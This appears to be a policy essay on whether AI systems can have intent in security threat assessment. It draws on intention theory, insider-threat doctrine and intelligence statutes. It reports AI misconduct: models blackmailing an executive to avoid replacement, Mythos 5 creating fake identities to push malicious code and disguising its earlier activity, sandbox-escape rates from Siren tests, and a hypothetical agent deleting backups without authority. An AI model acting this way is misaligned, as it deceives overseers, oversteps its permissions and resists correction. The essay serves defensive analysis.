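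Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a flaw in this last step. Consider a video app whose algorithm gains utility whenever the user keeps watching. The best result for it is a user who falls asleep with the app running, so under the 2018 definition the algorithm intends that, although it has no means of sending anyone to sleep. Ward and colleagues write their condition as follows, again in simplified form:

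E(π) ≤ E(π′ with Y fixed in W).

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing what to do, and π′ is an alternative policy. Y is a set of outcomes, and W is the set of circumstances in which those outcomes are held fixed. Neither set may contain anything unnecessary. W therefore excludes a user who would have slept through the video anyway, so the algorithm does not intend to keep that user watching.

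Both conditions depend on what the agent believes and values, which nobody can read off a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version that uses only behaviour:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed in W).

M is a situation and Γ(M) is what the system does in it. If the system acts differently once someone has guaranteed an outcome, then that outcome was part of its reason for acting. The researchers prove that the two versions agree for a system that always does what it judges best and changes course only when it gains by doing so. No real system fully meets these conditions, but the test is still usable. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent that had learned to run right, it carried on to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route, which means it had intended to get the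 coin.

### The deleted backups

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to move its customer records to a new server. Old backups, the only ones the company has, take up most of the new server's disk. The migration will run automatically once there is room. The agent can either delete the backups or leave them and let the migration fail.

If the agent values a finished migration at 10, the extra step of deleting the backups at -1, and the backups themselves at 0, then deleting them is worth 9 and leaving them alone is worth 0, so it deletes them. We can find out what it intended by checking, for each outcome, whether leaving the backups alone would have been worth at least 9 if that outcome had come about without the agent deleting anything.

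| Outcome that comes about anyway | How it might happen | Value of not deleting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The migration finishes | An engineer does it by hand | 10 | Intended as an end |
| The disk has enough room | Someone installs a bigger disk | 10 | Intended as a means |
| The files are off this disk | Someone moves them elsewhere | 10 | Intended as a means |
| The company has no usable backup | The files are corrupt but still take up room | 0 | Not intended |

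Both ends and means count as intent under the formula. The agent values the finished migration directly, but it values an empty disk only as a way to finish the migration. If someone cancelled the job, an empty disk would be worth nothing to it.

The last two rows are close, and the choice between them can depend on how the analyst defines the variables. An analyst who used a single variable, "backups destroyed", would conclude that the agent intended to destroy the backups as a means of making room. If the analyst split it into "files off this disk" and "no usable backup", the loss would count as a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner meet the same difficulty in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the collision and the death are modeled as separate events, the person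 at the lever intended to hit the man but not to kill him. If they are modeled as one event, the person intended the death. They think the second model is right for someone who cannot even imagine the man surviving. Whether the backup agent intended the loss likewise depends on whether it had any notion of clearing the disk without losing the data, and two analysts with identical logs could reasonably disagree about its intent.

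The result also depends on the alternatives. Suppose the agent could have asked an engineer for a bigger disk, and that it subtracts 3 for the day's wait, which makes asking worth 7. Asking would also get the migration finished, so finishing doesn't explain why the agent deleted the backups instead of asking. Without the wait, asking would be worth 10, so the agent intended to avoid the wait. It is therefore true both that the agent deleted the backups to finish rather than fail, and that it deleted them to finish without waiting for a person. A security officer ought to be more interested in the second reason.

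None of this shows whether the agent foresaw the loss. It may have known that these were the only copies and accepted the loss as a side effect, or it may have mistaken them for duplicates. In the philosophers' standard example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him when nerves make him lose control of the car, and he runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

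An investigator could run the migration again with a note saying that no other backups exist. If the agent deletes them anyway, it is at least willing to accept the loss. If it stops, that suggests it hadn't known, though an example from GPT-4 makes this inference less safe. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or it may have known all along and the name led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. A note about the backups could similarly make the agent more cautious without giving it any new information.

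### Do present systems plan?

GPT-4 could already choose means to an end in a small way. Ward and colleagues told it to make a user say "banana" once. It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. When they told it the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the conversation towards monkeys first. These were single demonstrations, and people supplied the goal. Anthropic's blackmail experiments come close to the same test on a larger scale, since no model blackmailed anyone once the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals.

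A more striking case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests unreleased models for dangerous capabilities. Fourie recounts that during a cyber-security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. These steps make sense only together, because a fake identity is useless without someone to fool. Assuming that the model wanted the code approved and knew that people could stop it would have helped anyone predict its next move. Fourie calls the incident anecdotal, and people had set the final goal, but an investigator would call the same behavior intentional in a human contractor.

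The evidence is weaker if intent requires lasting commitment, as Bratman thought. Experiments so far have not shown a model keeping a goal of its own from one setting to the next, and models tend to become less consistent the longer they work. So present systems can have intent as plan within a task, usually in the choice of means, but nobody has shown that they keep it for months, as a government can.

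The most serious objection is that only something with a mind, or at least a life, can have a plan. Barandiaran and Almendros, whose work Fourie cites, belong to a school that bases agency on the way living things organise themselves. On this view, an agent maintains its own boundary, has standards set by what it needs to go on existing, and actively regulates its dealings with its surroundings. They conclude that a language model does none of these things and so is not an agent, which means that finishing the migration or failing to is neither good nor bad for it.

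But if intent requires a mind, the threat formula's usual subjects might not have intent either. Analysts wrote about the Soviet Union's intentions for 45 years, although it had no consciousness. The philosopher Christian List counts something as an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. Firms, courts and governments qualify, and List thinks electronic systems could too.

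Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, disagrees about the firms. He argues that a corporation's actions always originate with its members, and that only people have intentions in the full sense. Groups have them only in an "as if" sense, by analogy or for legal convenience. This points to a difference between the Soviet Union and Mythos 5. The Soviet Union's intentions had officials behind them who had intentions of their own, whereas no one at the Institute or at Anthropic need have wanted that maintainer deceived.

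Even so, threat analysts have never needed intent in the full sense. They needed to know whether Soviet policy was directed at some end and would adapt to obstacles, and they could often work that out without knowing who had originated it. If "as if" intent was enough to make a state a threat, it should be enough for software that pursues an end as persistently. Whether the software deserves praise, blame or sympathy is a separate question.

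### Ill will, and what MI5's chief said

An AI with ill will would want to harm someone even when the harm served no other purpose. No experiment has found this. The closest case is the version of GPT-4o that said, after training on insecure code, that AIs should enslave humans. But its bad answers had no common purpose, and a system that has learned from so much human writing can produce hostile sentences without feeling ill will toward anyone. The blackmailing models did not obviously feel ill will toward the executive either, who was in their way.

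Much of what security services guard against involves little malice. Japan wanted oil and rubber, and a burglar wants silver. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man bombs his cousin's lunch table because the cousin stands between him and an inheritance. He is greedy rather than hateful, and he would not have bothered if the cousin had been about to die anyway, but he is still a threat. Some people reason that a machine without malice is no more a threat than a falling rock. This is inconsistent, because they require ill will of software but not of people.

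This distinction also explains McCallum's remark that AI may never "mean" Britain harm but could still cause it, which looked like a contradiction under the threat formula. If "mean" refers to ill will, he doubts that AI will ever have any and makes a loose forecast that it could do damage anyway. Both claims can be true, and they conflict only if we treat ill will as the whole of intent.

McCallum also spoke of systems that might "evade" human oversight, which sounds like intent as plan. The House of Lords Library's briefing on the speech distinguishes this active loss of control, in which the system undermines its supervisors, from passive loss of control. Active loss can happen because somebody designed the system to do this or because training left it with the wrong goal. Passive loss requires no plan on the system's part, since people may stop supervising it because its decisions are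 too fast or complicated to follow, or because they trust it too much. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the speech also covered states using AI to manipulate elections and improve cyberattacks, where the intent belongs to people. Only some of the dangers McCallum described therefore raise the question of what an AI intends.

### Does an analyst need to know the reason?

A threat score should count the loss of the backups whether the agent destroyed them as a means or merely accepted their loss. The difference is unlikely to matter to a customer whose records are gone. An analyst who counted only what the agent intended would score the loss at zero, although it is the most serious harm in the example.

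Ward and colleagues use a legal distinction between direct intent, which covers only what the agent wanted, and indirect intent, which also covers side effects that were almost certain. Someone who blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance on it doesn't want the passengers dead, but has indirect intent to kill them. Ward and colleagues' own definition covers only direct intent, so it is useful for explaining an agent's behaviour but poorly suited to assessing the total harm the agent would cause.

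Reasons do matter to anyone trying to prevent the harm. Bratman compared two bomber pilots. One attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill children in the school next door. The other bombs the school to terrorise the enemy into surrender. Suppose the children are evacuated the night before. The first pilot's attack stays the same, but the second has to find out where the children went to carry out his plan.

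Similarly, suppose the migration agent deletes the backups in 30 of every 100 migrations that run short of disk space. The risk to the backups in those migrations is 30 percent, whatever the agent's reason. But if it deletes them only to make room, a bigger disk should cut that risk to nearly zero. Locking the backups would be a worse remedy, since the agent would still be short of space and might delete something else. A spare copy on another machine would be safe, because the agent has no reason to look for it. If its goal were to destroy the backups, a bigger disk wouldn't help, and the agent would try to delete the spare copy too.

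So the analyst can usually leave the reason out of the score, as long as the score covers side effects, but has to consider it before recommending a defence.

### Who counts as the actor?

People who see AI as a normal technology attribute any intent to humans, while those who expect increasingly autonomous systems think an AI could have its own. The Federation of American Scientists study also describes a "mirage" camp, which thinks AI is overhyped. This camp thinks only people act, and AI matters because people promote it, invest in it and deploy it badly.

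The study does not choose between these views. It advises policymakers to first ask who or what a proposal treats as the actor. This is good advice, because people who disagree about the actor can argue at length about "AI risk" without noticing that they mean different things. The study describes the danger of AI as a threat actor as coming from harmful intermediate goals that a system pursues beyond human control. Such goals count as intent in the sense of a plan that uses harm as a means, which doesn't require ill will. The study calls the experimental evidence early and limited, reports that critics dispute how to interpret it, and adds that greater capability does not automatically produce harmful intent.

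It also describes a case that fits neither the human actor nor the machine. An officer who relies on software to rank possible responses still makes the decision, but the software affects which responses look feasible or urgent. If it always lists a strike first and a telephone call ninth, an analyst would rightly attribute intent to the officer who orders the strike, but that officer might have made the call if the ranking had been different. Neither the officer nor the software is hostile, so an analyst who looked only for a hostile person or machine would miss the software's influence.

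### Does talk of intent let the makers off?

Many researchers would rather avoid the word "intent". Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist whom Ward and colleagues cite, warns against describing language models with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends", because readers will assume a human psychology that may not be there. There is also a practical worry that saying the agent "decided" to delete the backups draws attention away from the people who gave it permission to delete things.

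This worry has some basis. Fourie writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported their systems taking unauthorised and in some cases illegal actions, and that nobody has ascribed those actions to the companies or to the developers who set up the tests. In December 2026 the British spy chief whose warning the Associated Press reported urged developers to keep humans involved in all key decisions. One benefit of doing so is that there would be a person to ask about the intent behind each decision.

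However, saying that a system intended something does not have to reduce anyone else's responsibility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately from intention. Someone's degree of blame for an outcome, compared with an alternative they could have taken, is

blame = δ × (N − c) / N.

Here δ is how much more likely the choice made the outcome, and c is the extra cost of the alternative. N is a number larger than any of the costs involved, and it sets how far cost counts as an excuse. Suppose an engineer gives the migration agent permission to delete files, which raises the chance of losing the backups from 1 percent to 30 percent, so δ is 0.29. Withholding permission would have added 5 units of inconvenience, so c is 5, and N is 100. The engineer's blame is 0.29 × 95/100, or about 0.28, regardless of what the agent intended.

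The engineer cannot plead ignorance either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the calculation to use the probabilities that a person should have had, as with a drunk driver who sincerely believed the road was safe. So a company that never tested its agent on a full disk cannot reduce its blame by saying it had no idea what would happen.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach works less well when many people are involved. In their example, fishermen together destroy a fishery. If each one reasonably believes that the others will overfish whatever he does, his restraint would make almost no difference, so his blame under their approach is close to zero. An AI system may have a developer, a cloud provider, a firm that adapted it and a customer who switched it on, and each could say that the others would have cut corners anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest also judging the group as if it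 were a single agent, in which case the fishermen's blame is close to 1. They leave the question of how to divide that blame among the members for further research.

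## Does it matter that no foreign power directs the system?

A bank clerk who secretly moves customers' money into a private account still works for the bank. The bank is the clerk's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, but it does not want the theft. A misaligned AI in a government data centre is in a similar position. If it falsifies records in pursuit of a goal it picked up in training, nobody at the ministry it works for or in a foreign government asked it to.

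Whether such a system can have intent without a foreign power directing it is a question of logic. A security agency's responsibility for noticing that intent is much less clear-cut, because it depends on how governments have defined the agency's duties.

### Intent without a principal

Singer's equation has no term for an outside party directing the actor. He didn't need one, because he was writing about the American and Soviet governments, which made their own decisions.

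A rule that intent always needs a principal would also defeat itself. Under that rule, Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, would have intent because Moscow directed him and had intent of its own. But then Moscow would need someone directing it, and so would whoever directed Moscow. Unless the chain goes on forever, it ends with an actor whose intent comes from no one else, which the rule doesn't allow. People may still insist that this actor must be a human or a group of humans. That is the objection that only something with a mind can have a plan, and it applies equally to systems built at home and abroad.

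Direction by a foreign power does make a practical difference. If a foreign government directs a saboteur, the victim can expel its diplomats or threaten to retaliate, and the government may then call the saboteur off. A misaligned AI has no such government behind it, so any remedy has to work on the system itself or on what it can reach.

### What the statutes cover

Suppose an American company trains a model in Virginia and the Pentagon uses it to manage spare parts. No foreign intelligence service has tampered with the model, but it has learned a goal that nobody intended, and it starts to falsify stock records.

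Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2023), a section of the National Security Act, foreign intelligence means "information relating to the capabilities, intentions, or activities" of "foreign governments or ...". The term also covers international terrorist activities. Like Singer's equation, the definition includes capabilities and intentions, but it also specifies whose they must be. The model in Virginia is not a government, an organisation or a person, and it is not foreign. Information about its goals is therefore not foreign intelligence, unless a foreign service turns out to have tampered with the model.

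The definition of counterintelligence excludes the model for a similar reason. It includes protection against sabotage, and falsifying military stock records can fairly be called sabotage. But although the definition also mentions international terrorism, the only sabotage it covers is that "conducted by or on behalf of" foreign governments, organisations or persons.

The broader American term "national intelligence" is more likely to cover the model. It includes information from inside or outside the country that concerns more than one agency and involves threats to the United States, its people, property or interests. Those threats need not involve anyone foreign. However, the term refers to "all intelligence", and under the same section intelligence "includes" foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. If those are the only kinds, the model is still excluded. Reading "includes" to allow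 other kinds seems more natural, since Congress used the stricter word "means" to define each of those two.

Britain has no exact counterpart to the American definition of foreign intelligence, but the law governing MI6, its foreign intelligence service, comes close. Under the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, MI6 deals with "the actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands". That wording does not cover a model trained and running in Manchester, which is neither a person nor outside the British Islands.

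MI5 has wider duties under the *Security Service Act 1989*, which charges it with protecting national security, "in particular" against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, agents of foreign powers and attempts to undermine parliamentary democracy. Because "in particular" introduces examples, MI5's function can also cover dangers that are not listed, so McCallum could raise autonomous AI in 2025 without going beyond the Act. But MI5's separate duty to protect the country's economic well-being covers only threats from persons outside the British Islands. If a trading system trained in Britain wrecked British pension funds, MI5 would have to treat the damage as a national security matter or leave it to another body.

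Australia also draws the line by location. The *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Act 1979* (November 2024 compilation) defines foreign intelligence as "intelligence about the capabilities, intentions or activities of people or organisations outside Australia". This would cover intelligence about an Australian accountant living in Bali but not about a model running in Brisbane. If a company moved the model to servers in Singapore, the model would be outside Australia but would still be neither a person nor an organisation.

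The Australian definition of "security" covers a list of harms "whether directed from, or committed within, Australia or not". One is an attack on the defence system, meaning activities that are "intended to, and are likely to" hinder the Defence Force or other defence work. An Australian version of the spare-parts model would probably hinder the Defence Force. But if it falsified the records to make its own performance look better, the hindrance would be a side effect. On a strict reading of "intended", it would then fall outside this part of the definition because it lacked the required intent, not because no foreign power was involved. Politically motivated violence, another harm on the list, includes acts of violence or unlawful harm that are "intended or likely" to achieve a political objective, so likelihood alone can be enough.

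| Legal term | Whose conduct it covers | Home-trained system with no foreign involvement |
|---|---|---|
| US foreign intelligence | Foreign governments, organisations and persons; international terrorists | Outside |
| US counterintelligence | Spying, sabotage and assassination by or for the same | Outside |
| US national intelligence | Anyone, if the threat concerns more than one agency | Probably inside |
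| MI6's functions | Persons outside the British Islands | Outside |
| MI5's national security function | No fixed limit | Inside, if the harm is grave enough |
| Australian foreign intelligence | People and organisations outside Australia | Outside |
| Australian security | Anyone, for most of the listed harms | Inside, if it fits a listed harm |

These definitions affect who is responsible for examining such a system, though what an agency may do also depends on many other laws. Officers assigned to study foreigners have little reason to examine a system their own government bought.

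### Why governments look for a foreign hand

The restriction makes sense because agencies use methods against foreign targets that most people would not tolerate at home. The US Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, after inquiries found agencies spying on Americans for political ends. Investigators who wanted a warrant under the Act had to link their target to a foreign power.

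That link was hard to show for terrorists who seemed to work alone. In August 2001, FBI agents in Minneapolis wanted to search the laptop of Zacarias Moussaoui, a French flight student, but headquarters doubted they could connect him to a foreign power. A later bill was meant to permit surveillance of "lone wolf" foreign terrorists by removing the required link, according to a U.S. Senate report on it. Congress enacted such a rule in 2004. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, the rule never applied to "U.S. persons", broadly citizens and permanent residents, and it expired in March 2020.

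Congress removed the requirement that the actor work for a foreign power, but still required the actor to be foreign. This shows that legislators can adapt the law to a new kind of actor, although this change would not have helped with a domestic AI.

A more recent British law, the *National Security Act 2023*, focuses on whom a person acts for. Conduct meets its "foreign power condition" only if it is "for or on behalf of a foreign power" and the person knows this or ought to. That makes sense in a law aimed at hostile states, but a home-grown AI could wreck a power station without meeting any part of the condition.

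The case for the restriction is weaker when the suspect is software, because a model has no privacy to protect. But its users do, and an agency that reads a ministry chatbot's logs for signs of a wrong goal will also read what officials have asked it.

Britain has given some of this work to the AI Security Institute, which is not an intelligence agency. The House of Lords Library describes a team there that designs ways to stop AI systems undermining human control. In one arrangement, an automated monitor flags suspicious actions and people check them. This can work the same way whether a foreign service or faulty training caused the behaviour.

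### The London bombers

Security services have faced threats from their own citizens before. One of Vandepeer's test cases is the attack of 7 July 2005, in which four British men blew themselves up on three London Underground trains and a bus, killing 52 other people. Two of the men had visited Pakistan the previous winter and had probably met members of al-Qaeda there. A year after the attack, the British government still could not say how much direction they had received.

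About six weeks before the London bombings of July 2005, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre lowered the national threat level, judging that no group had both the current intent and the capability to attack Britain. That judgement was wrong about the four bombers. They had decided to kill people and had learned to make bombs, and an analyst who knew this would have rated the threat as high without having to establish what role al-Qaeda played.

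Whether a network abroad had sent the bombers did matter for preventing further attacks, because such a network might have sent others, and its messages and couriers could lead investigators to them. Two weeks after the bombings, four more men tried to bomb London's transport system, but their devices failed to explode properly. Detectives had reason to ask whether someone had organised both groups.

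The bombers show that a threat can arise at home and be serious before anyone has found a group or government directing it. They are a weaker precedent for AI because they were people with a known ideology, and terrorism law already applied to them.

### Insiders and the "unwittingly" clause

Insiders, who have authorised access to an organisation's information, systems or people, are a closer parallel. Some of the best-known American insiders worked for a foreign power and some did not. Hanssen spied for Moscow, and Ana Montes, a senior analyst of Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Havana. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave classified reports and diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks without working for any state. Terry Childs, a network engineer, refused to give San Francisco's officials control of parts of the city's computer network.

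American insider-threat doctrine covers all four. Pistillo and colleagues, in their memorandum on misaligned AI from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, start from a definition that a government task force issued in 2012. It defines the threat as the risk that insiders will use their access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm American security. This definition doesn't require a foreign power or ill will, and the word "unwittingly" means it doesn't require a plan either. An official who opens a malicious email and lets hackers into a defence network can qualify, and so can one who leaks a document believing it will do good.

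What remains is close to intent as forecast, since the definition concerns what an insider will do. But the definition puts the careless official in the same category as Hanssen, which is convenient for a security officer who has to protect the files from both. This blurs the line between threat and hazard, so calling an AI an insider threat does not show that the AI intends anything.

Pistillo and colleagues reduce the doctrine to a two-part test: an insider has authorised access to something valuable, and takes actions that can damage national security, whether on purpose or not. On access, they point out that AI models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks and that its GenAI.mil service has reached more than 1.3 million users. On damaging actions, they match behaviour seen in laboratory tests to categories in government manuals. A model that secretly reports wrongdoing to outsiders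 could be leaking if the information were classified, and one that copies itself out of a government system could be committing theft.

They conclude that the insider risk from AI is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. This is largely right about the damage, since a leaked list of agents endangers them equally whoever leaked it. The spare-parts model in Virginia would also meet both parts of the test, without anyone having to decide what it intended. But a badly written backup program that copied secret files to a public website would meet them too. The test is a good guide to what needs watching, but it does not distinguish a system that will look for ways around security controls from one that will not, and a security officer needs to know which kind is on the network.

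The written rules lag behind the doctrine. Pistillo and colleagues point out that most American rules, including a provision of the 2017 defence authorisation act and the manual for defence contractors, define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel". They suggest that models may therefore pose a greater risk than staff, who already face vetting and monitoring. They want agencies to test each model in conditions like those of its job, monitor it continuously, and decide in advance what behaviour will make it lose its access.

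The argument that the gap makes models riskier than people is plausible but unproven, because agencies also test software and defend their networks under other rules. But network defenders look for outsiders breaking in, and software testers check whether a product meets its specification. A model that uses its own valid password to do something its owner never wanted could get past both.

### A counterintelligence officer for machines

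*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) proposes giving this job to a new kind of officer. Graves chairs intelligence and security studies at The Citadel, an American military college, and is thinking mainly of intelligence agencies. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director said that within a couple of years AI "co-workers" would help the agency's analysts draft key judgements.

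The officer would have a security clearance, a background in counterintelligence and enough technical knowledge to follow a model audit, and would work for the agency rather than the AI company. Day to day, the officer would check which data each AI had used, which reports it had helped write, and whether it behaved differently when the stakes were high. Agencies periodically recheck cleared staff, and Graves wants them to recheck models too. The officer would not deal with models that merely give false answers. The job would start with systems that are hard to inspect and have trusted access, some discretion and influence over what the agency believes.

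Kim Philby is the most useful of Graves's historical comparisons. Philby spied for the Soviet Union while running MI6's anti-Soviet section, so he could steal secrets and also influence how his own service understood the Soviet Union. A model that summarises an agency's incoming reports has some of the same influence. Suppose it has spent six months leaving out reports that contradict the agency's existing view. Its maker can retrain it in a week, but only the agency can work out which of its assessments relied on those summaries and who acted on them.

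Graves uses "counterintelligence" more broadly than American law does. The statutory definition requires the involvement of a foreign party or an international terrorist. The insider-threat rules don't, but most of them apply only to people. A misaligned model trained in the United States therefore falls outside the definition and most of the rules. Congress could fix this by adding a few words to either the definition or the rules, and the rules seem the better choice because they already cover harm that nobody directed.

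The idea of treating AI as an insider is a little older than these proposals. Paul Martin, a former head of Britain's protective security authority, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute argued for it in early 2025 in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and suggest replacing "person" with "entity". Their definition doesn't require anyone to be directing the insider, but when they mention that AIs can cause harm intentionally, their example is an AI that a hostile state or criminals have subverted.

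*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares insiders on several scales, including how deliberate their actions are, how well they conceal them and how far an outsider directs them. On the scale of outside direction, Robert Hanssen would be high, Chelsea Manning low, and a misaligned model that nobody has tampered with at the bottom. Martin and Mercer think that the insiders who can do the most harm are those whom a capable outsider recruits and directs. That is a reason to check first whether an outsider is directing the insider, but not to stop investigating if there isn't one.

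### Where the comparison with people fails

Many of the methods security officers use to catch insiders rely on financial records or on sources inside the foreign service that runs the spy. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his salary, and investigators caught him partly by following his finances. The FBI identified its own agent Robert Hanssen as a spy only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. A misaligned AI that no foreign power directs has no personal finances to investigate, and no foreign service keeps a file on it that a defector could sell, so investigators would lack some of the best evidence.

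Ordinary vetting doesn't transfer well to AI either. Martin and Mercer find no direct equivalent for checks on a job applicant's debts, suspicious travel or criminal associates. The nearest substitutes are test results, the developer's published description of the model and an examination of its training data. Measures used on existing staff, such as limits on access, automated monitoring and investigation of leads, transfer much better. Deterrence transfers badly. Martin and Mercer would aim it at outsiders who might try to recruit an AI, so there is nobody to deter when the wrong goal came from training.

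They also thought a model was unlikely to turn hostile solely because it was about to be decommissioned, since current models are not self-aware. Three months later, Anthropic published experiments in which models blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement. The scenario was artificial, but the prediction rested on the assumption that a model would need something like human resentment to act this way.

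An AI system can also be copied, unlike a person, and this undermines some familiar safeguards. Suppose an agency has 1,000 officers, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being a hostile insider. It should expect one, and the chance of having at least one is about 63 percent. If the agency instead runs 1,000 copies of a single model, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that training gave that model a harmful goal, the expected number of harmful copies is also one. But there is a 99.9 percent chance that no copy has the goal and a 0.1 percent chance that all 1,000 do.

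Requiring two people to approve a dangerous action gives less protection when both are replaced by copies of the same model. If one officer in a thousand is hostile, the chance that any two are both hostile is one in a million. With two copies of a model it is still one in a thousand, because a copy is likely to approve what another copy proposes. Real copies won't always act alike, since their instructions and tasks differ, but they are much less independent than two human colleagues. Martin and Mercer sensibly suggest using models from different vendors to check one another. Similar behaviour in many places also need not mean that someone is coordinating it. It was reasonable to suspect a common organiser after the second group of London bombers, but copies of a model can all do the same thing because they had the same training.

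Other differences favour the investigator. Graves points out that an agency can pause a model, copy it and question it in ways that no human officer would permit. It can present a model with the same temptation a thousand times and partly inspect the model's internal activity. Graves argues that an agency that has these means but does not use them will find that choice hard to defend later.

### When the assessor helped to cause the intent

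A government assessing a foreign army did not choose that army's aims, although it may have influenced them by arming itself, as in Singer's arms race. With a domestic AI, the assessor's own side had a much more direct influence, because a company in the same country chose the training data and the scoring rule. The customer may also have contributed, since Pistillo and colleagues cite a report that Pentagon data was used to fine-tune a model. Well-meaning staff may later keep adjusting a model's instructions until it behaves in ways nobody planned, which Martin and Mercer call "prompt-rot".

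Employers influence human insiders too. Most known insiders turn against their employer after they are hired, perhaps partly because they were passed over for promotion or had a bad manager. But employers hire adults whose character other people formed, while an AI developer also forms the system's character, usually without being able to predict exactly what will result.

When no foreign power directs the system, the assessor has some advantages. Records of the training exist, and the owner can hand them over, whereas a rival military would not hand over its own records. The owner can also try to change the system's goal directly instead of deterring the system from acting on it.

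It also creates a conflict of interest. An army that overestimates a foreign rival's intent may get a bigger budget. A ministry that has spent three years and a great deal of money on an AI system has an incentive to underestimate the system's intent, because finding a harmful goal would count against its own project. Martin and Mercer complain that technology companies fund or carry out much of the research on AI safety and security, and compare this to the years when tobacco companies sponsored most research on smoking. Graves's officer would be independent of the company but not of the agency, which may by then depend on the model for its daily work.

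Retraining also makes an earlier assessment out of date, since a model that passed its tests in March may have different goals after an update in June. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations may examine such updates less closely than the original system.

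## Can an AI's intent be estimated and multiplied by its capability?

An agency that accepts responsibility for a home-trained AI system still has to estimate what the system will do. To use the threat formula, it must then multiply that estimate by the system's capability.

People who test AI systems ask about capability, propensity and opportunity, and seldom about intent. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses these three terms when it discusses how people might lose control of AI. Propensity is how often a system takes a given kind of action in stated conditions when it is able to. Opportunity is the access and circumstances that let it use a capability. The agent that deletes backups in 30 of every 100 migrations short of disk space has a propensity of 30 percent in those conditions. If it has no permission to delete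 files, it has no opportunity and cannot delete the backups, however capable it is.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the same vocabulary. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists auditing models for "concerning propensities" before deployment among the things AI safety increasingly depends on.

### Propensity as a forecast

Propensity is close to intent when intent means a forecast of behavior, since neither requires a plan or ill will. But testers can put a model in the same situation as often as they like, changing one fact each time, whereas Carter's advisers had to infer Soviet intent from a single invasion of Afghanistan.

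But using a count from past tests to forecast behavior in a new situation requires an argument that the situation resembles the tests. That argument is the weak point of most estimates of what an AI will do.

### What recent tests found

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a propensity test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before release. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Siren gives the agent a routine job in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness, and leaves something outside that would help finish the job. One of the post's headings describes the change in question as from "can it escape" to "will it?"

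According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the test has 26 kinds of faulty sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a password or a simulated internet service. Some tasks add pressure, such as a tight deadline, but none includes an instruction or permission to leave the sandbox. A second, properly secured sandbox surrounds the first, so an escape does no damage.

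Anthropic separately counts how often a model reaches outside its sandbox or tries to, how often it uses what is there, and how often it does so without reasonable authorisation, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. Claude Mythos 5 engaged in misaligned use in 25.8 percent of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 12.7 percent. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and the Claude 5.5 models, the rate was between 0.6 and 1.6 percent, though these newest models reached outside or tried to in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, finds this contrast more reassuring than alarming.

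It is hard to settle on a single number for intent, because two analysts could get 0.3 and 0.01 from the same test of the same model by counting different actions. Choosing the lower number also means accepting someone's judgement about what counted as reasonable authorisation, so the grading reintroduces a question about the agent's reasons.

The conditions matter as much as the choice of action. When the instructions described the sandbox and its limits, and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68 to 96 percent, and to about 2 percent of scenarios or fewer for the newest models. The scenarios were designed to be tempting, and the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its products. Anthropic warns against reading any of the rates as probabilities for real use. Kehm's objection that capability exists only in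 stated circumstances applies equally to propensity.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a smaller set of tests, the ones in which Mythos 5 created fake identities to get malicious code approved. AISI had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber-security safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. That is 21 percent, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent, even under the same conditions.

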